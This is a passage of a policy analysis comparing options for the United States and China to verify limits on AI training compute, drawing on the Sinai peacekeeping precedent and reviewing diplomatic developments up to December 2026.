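The gates would need closer watching than in the Sinai, where the terrain kept artillery on the road, because a person could carry a few chips out in a bag. But a run of 10^26 operations needs thousands of chips, along with servers, power and cooling, so small losses would matter less than a missing truckload.

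Inspectors could also limit their questions, as the Americans did at the two stations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes a similar ideal for AI, a system that would show one party that another was following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. Sensors could help answer limited questions, such as whether a seal had broken, the number of chips had changed, or the facility had used more electricity than it declared.

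It is harder to establish how much computation went into one model, because that depends on what the chips were doing and which results belonged to the same model. A verifier would probably have to examine some of the computation directly. Baker and colleagues propose repeating randomly chosen parts of the declared training on secure chips that both sides can supervise. Outside sensors would then help show that the operator had not left a large amount of computation out of its declaration.

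Governments could also choose limits that are easier to measure. Under the same assumptions, a facility limited to 11 megawatts and about 7,900 chips would need a year to perform 10^26 operations. Inspectors could check those limits by metering the power and counting the chips, although they would also have to prevent the operator from connecting several sites or installing faster chips.

Such a limit would restrict inference as much as training, so a company with millions of users might find it unacceptable. Egypt and Israel accepted a similar compromise when they limited all soldiers and tanks near the line, including those used only for defense.

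## Who could monitor AI facilities for the United States and China?

No outside country has the influence over the United States and China that the United States had over Egypt and Israel, so the two powers would mostly have to monitor each other. The most workable arrangement is probably for them to build sensors together and have inspectors from both countries install and guard the equipment under a small organisation that both governments own. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to discuss AI risks and warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had publicly proposed letting monitors into AI facilities.

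### No outside power to rely on

Egypt or Israel could have lost American money and weapons by expelling the monitors. The United States and China do not depend on any third country in this way. Switzerland, for example, could send competent inspectors, but it could not penalize either power enough to deter it from expelling them.

The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem during the Cold War. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on national technical means such as satellites and seismographs.

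These methods would work less well for AI. A satellite can show roughly how large a data centre is, but not what its chips are computing. Harack and colleagues therefore conclude that neither country could reliably check compliance with rules on AI development without the other's cooperation.

The table compares four ways to organise that cooperation:

| Arrangement | Access | Technical skill | Independence | Ease of expulsion |
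|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side inspects the other | Potentially very good, but the host would fear spying | High | None, since the inspectors work for a rival | Easy, but the host would probably lose its own inspectors abroad |
| Jointly built sensors | Continuous, but limited to what the devices record | High in principle, though many devices are unfinished | Good, if both sides can examine the design | Easy to disconnect, but the other side would notice |
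| Staff from third countries | Less threatening to the host | Scarce, and partly dependent on American companies | Good on paper, but both powers could put pressure on the staff's governments | Easy, and cheaper than expelling a rival's inspectors |
| Organisation owned by both | Whatever the treaty allows | High, if it hires from both countries | Balanced between the two, but not neutral | A breach of the treaty, but hard to prevent |

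### Each side inspecting the other

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and support each country's own efforts to check on the other. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips.

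Occasional visits would not be enough to enforce this limit, which is a hundredth of the one in the earlier example. The 100-megawatt facility described there could perform 10^24 operations in less than ten hours.

The coalition would also ban groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, they would take about five years to reach the limit.

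The main objection is espionage, because an inspector skilled enough to recognise a hidden training run might also recognise a valuable new training method. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but they think a race to build AI far more capable than people would be worse. This argument will persuade only governments that also fear such a race.

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make that treaty possible. Missile inspectors did not need to learn how to build a better missile, and AI inspectors could similarly count chips and check seals without seeing a model. The risk of espionage is much greater if inspectors also need to know what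 the chips are computing.

Either government could expel the other's inspectors overnight, but it would expect to lose its own in return. Egypt did not face that risk when it ordered UN peacekeepers to leave in 1967, because it had no inspectors in Israel.

### Sensors that both sides build

Sensors could check some of the computing without showing it to a rival's inspectors. The jointly examined devices that Baker and colleagues propose include network taps, which copy the data passing between chips. Harack and colleagues describe how a system of this kind could keep the data secret:

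1. **Recording:** Devices in the operator's data centre calculate a short code from the data that passes between groups of chips. The code does not reveal the data, but the operator cannot later change the data without the code ceasing to match. Both governments receive the codes.
2. **Transfer:** The operator sends the data in encrypted form to a second data centre, which both governments have inspected and a neutral party runs.
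3. **Testing:** Computers there check the data against the codes, then run the other government's tests on it.
4. **Result:** Both governments receive the same result, and the second data centre deletes the data.

Egypt and Israel also received identical reports, but those reports described the intrusion itself. The United States and China would share only the codes and the test results, so they would have to trust the equipment much more.

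Trust is the main difficulty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that would act as a "trusted third party" and could also enforce the rules. China might reasonably doubt the neutrality of a mechanism inside an American chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the weaknesses of security features built into chips. Separate devices could avoid part of this problem, and operators could add some of them to existing chips.

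Harack and colleagues suggest using three separately designed systems, one from each side and one from a credible third party. If the systems' codes differed, all parties would receive an alert. This would make secret tampering harder but add more equipment to inspect and maintain.

The other objection is that most of this equipment is not ready. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects that have started work on parts of the system. Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo has a commercial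 interest in this technology, so the published tests will be better evidence of whether it works than Amodo's own optimism.

People would still be needed at facilities monitored by sensors. AI chips often fail, and an operator who opens a sealed group of servers to replace one could also tamper with it. Harack and colleagues propose having an inspector watch the repair, so someone would still have to decide which country's inspectors could enter.

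### Staff from third countries

A third country could provide those inspectors, run the neutral data centre, or both. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that an international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that study and test AI) oversee audits of companies' models, security and management. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tomsmilton argues that Britain should specialise in verification because of the expertise at its AI Security Institute (AISI).

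China might object to the American ties that help make AISI capable. AISI recruited technical staff from American AI developers, and it could access the Mythos model only because Anthropic, an American company, consented. A country with fewer American connections might be more acceptable to China but have fewer people able to do the work.

Even skilled and impartial staff would have trouble staying independent. The American duty officer in the Sinai could report an Israeli violation without fearing that Israel would retaliate against the United States. But a small country that accused China or the United States of cheating could lose trade or military protection.

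The best reply is to limit the third country's role. If it only guards a sealed data centre, and software that both powers have agreed on does the testing, its staff do not need to judge who has cheated or see any secret data. Harack and colleagues also suggest that several centres in different jurisdictions could check important cases independently.

The United States and China also could not expel the staff of a centre on neutral territory, though either could stop sending it data. Egypt could order UN soldiers to leave because they were on its soil, and the United States and China could do the same to inspectors at data centres on theirs.

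Egypt and Israel refused even support staff from other countries in 1977, but they already had a monitor they both trusted. The United States and China have no such monitor, so the refusal is weak evidence against using third-country monitors at AI facilities.

### An organisation owned by both powers

The plan from Scher and colleagues most closely resembles the MFO in structure. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. Keeping the council small would make the agreement easier to change quickly.

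*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses an International AI Agency with powers of inspection, but considers an agency of American allies more likely than one that includes China. It cites general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and fears of Chinese espionage. An agency without China might regulate its members well, but it could not tell the United States what was happening in Chinese data centres.

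The main objection to an organisation with two owners is that the owners could deadlock. Egypt and Israel can fall back on an American candidate to run the MFO, but the United States and China would have nobody to break a tie, so either could leave the top post empty or block the budget.

The United States and China could reduce this risk by giving the organisation little to decide. It could have two directors, and inspectors from both countries could work in pairs and automatically send the same measurements to both governments. Each government would judge for itself whether the other was complying. Inspections could continue during a political quarrel if the treaty had already settled the inspectors' access and several years of funding.

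A rule like the MFO's, that monitoring ends only if both countries agree, would also help, because expelling the monitors would then be a clear breach of the treaty.

### What would each power gain?

Egypt regained territory through the Sinai agreements, while Israel gained American aid and warning of any attack. No outside country could offer the United States and China comparable rewards, so each would have to gain something from the other.

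China's most obvious gain would be better access to American chips. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it could replace some export bans with narrower controls and let American companies sell more chips. China might therefore admit monitors to data centres that used imported chips, even if it kept monitors out of its other data centres.

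It is unclear how much China would give in return for those chips. The United States tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A few days later Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said China had ordered few of the H200s it could buy under licence because it was developing its own chips. But the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, so weak demand for it does not show that China would turn down a better one.

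China could also gain from the limit itself. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A shared limit would stop the United States from extending its lead, so it would be harder for Washington to accept.

The United States would mainly gain the ability to slow AI development without letting China overtake it. That is worth little to a government that does not want to slow down. At the November summit, President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (His administration prefers the term "SI", short for "super intelligence", to "AI".) Some in the industry are more interested. Amodo reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support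 tools for pacing AI development.

American companies would also bear much of the burden of inspection. Israel and Egypt opened their own armies to inspection, but many of the relevant American data centres are private property. The US government would have to require their owners to admit inspectors working for China, or at least devices that China had helped to design.

Both powers would be safer if monitoring helped prevent an AI accident or attack. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could quickly make rivals more willing to cooperate, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Israel's demand for early warning likewise followed the surprise attack of 1973. But it would be better to develop the monitoring equipment before such a shock, because a frightened government could not wait five years for it.

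### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

The White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The two governments also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

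On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

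This understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, as the Czech site volny.centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans must make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

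Neither government has explained how anyone would check the new understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitors at data centres could hardly check it, because they would not see whether an officer had approved a strike. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of work.

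The public record includes talks about risks, testing and incident warnings, but no proposal to monitor AI facilities. Officials may have raised the subject privately.

The incident channel would rely on each government to report on itself. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to their own government. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff for the work.

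The nearest Sinai equivalent to an AI warning is the advance notice the two armies gave each other of artillery practice. The Americans there could also check what was happening, but a government that received an AI warning would have only the sender's account and its own intelligence.

Opinions differ on whether the talks could lead to further cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their relationship. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought even a modest agreement could provide a basis for later cooperation. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

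### Evaluators invited by companies

Some AI companies already let outsiders test their models, but these evaluators differ from treaty monitors because the company chooses whom to invite and what to show them. According to tomsmilton, AISI was the only non-American government organisation to receive Mythos for safety testing.

The American government has encouraged more outside checks through a voluntary accord with AI companies. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. They would also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

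These auditors may make the models safer, but they give China little assurance about American AI development, because China did not choose them and has no right under the accord to see their findings. Egypt would similarly have had little reason to believe a count of Israeli tanks in the Sinai by an accountant Israel had hired.

Evaluators and treaty monitors also need different access. An evaluator studies how a particular model behaves and may need to use it for weeks. A monitor checking a limit on training may never need to use the model, but needs to know whether the company has secretly trained another one.

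The two jobs would overlap if a treaty required safety tests before a model's release. Baker and colleagues give the example of a test of how much a model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. Company evaluators could help design such tests, and the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected might be a first step. But the treaty would have to give both governments a say in who ran the tests and a right to the results.
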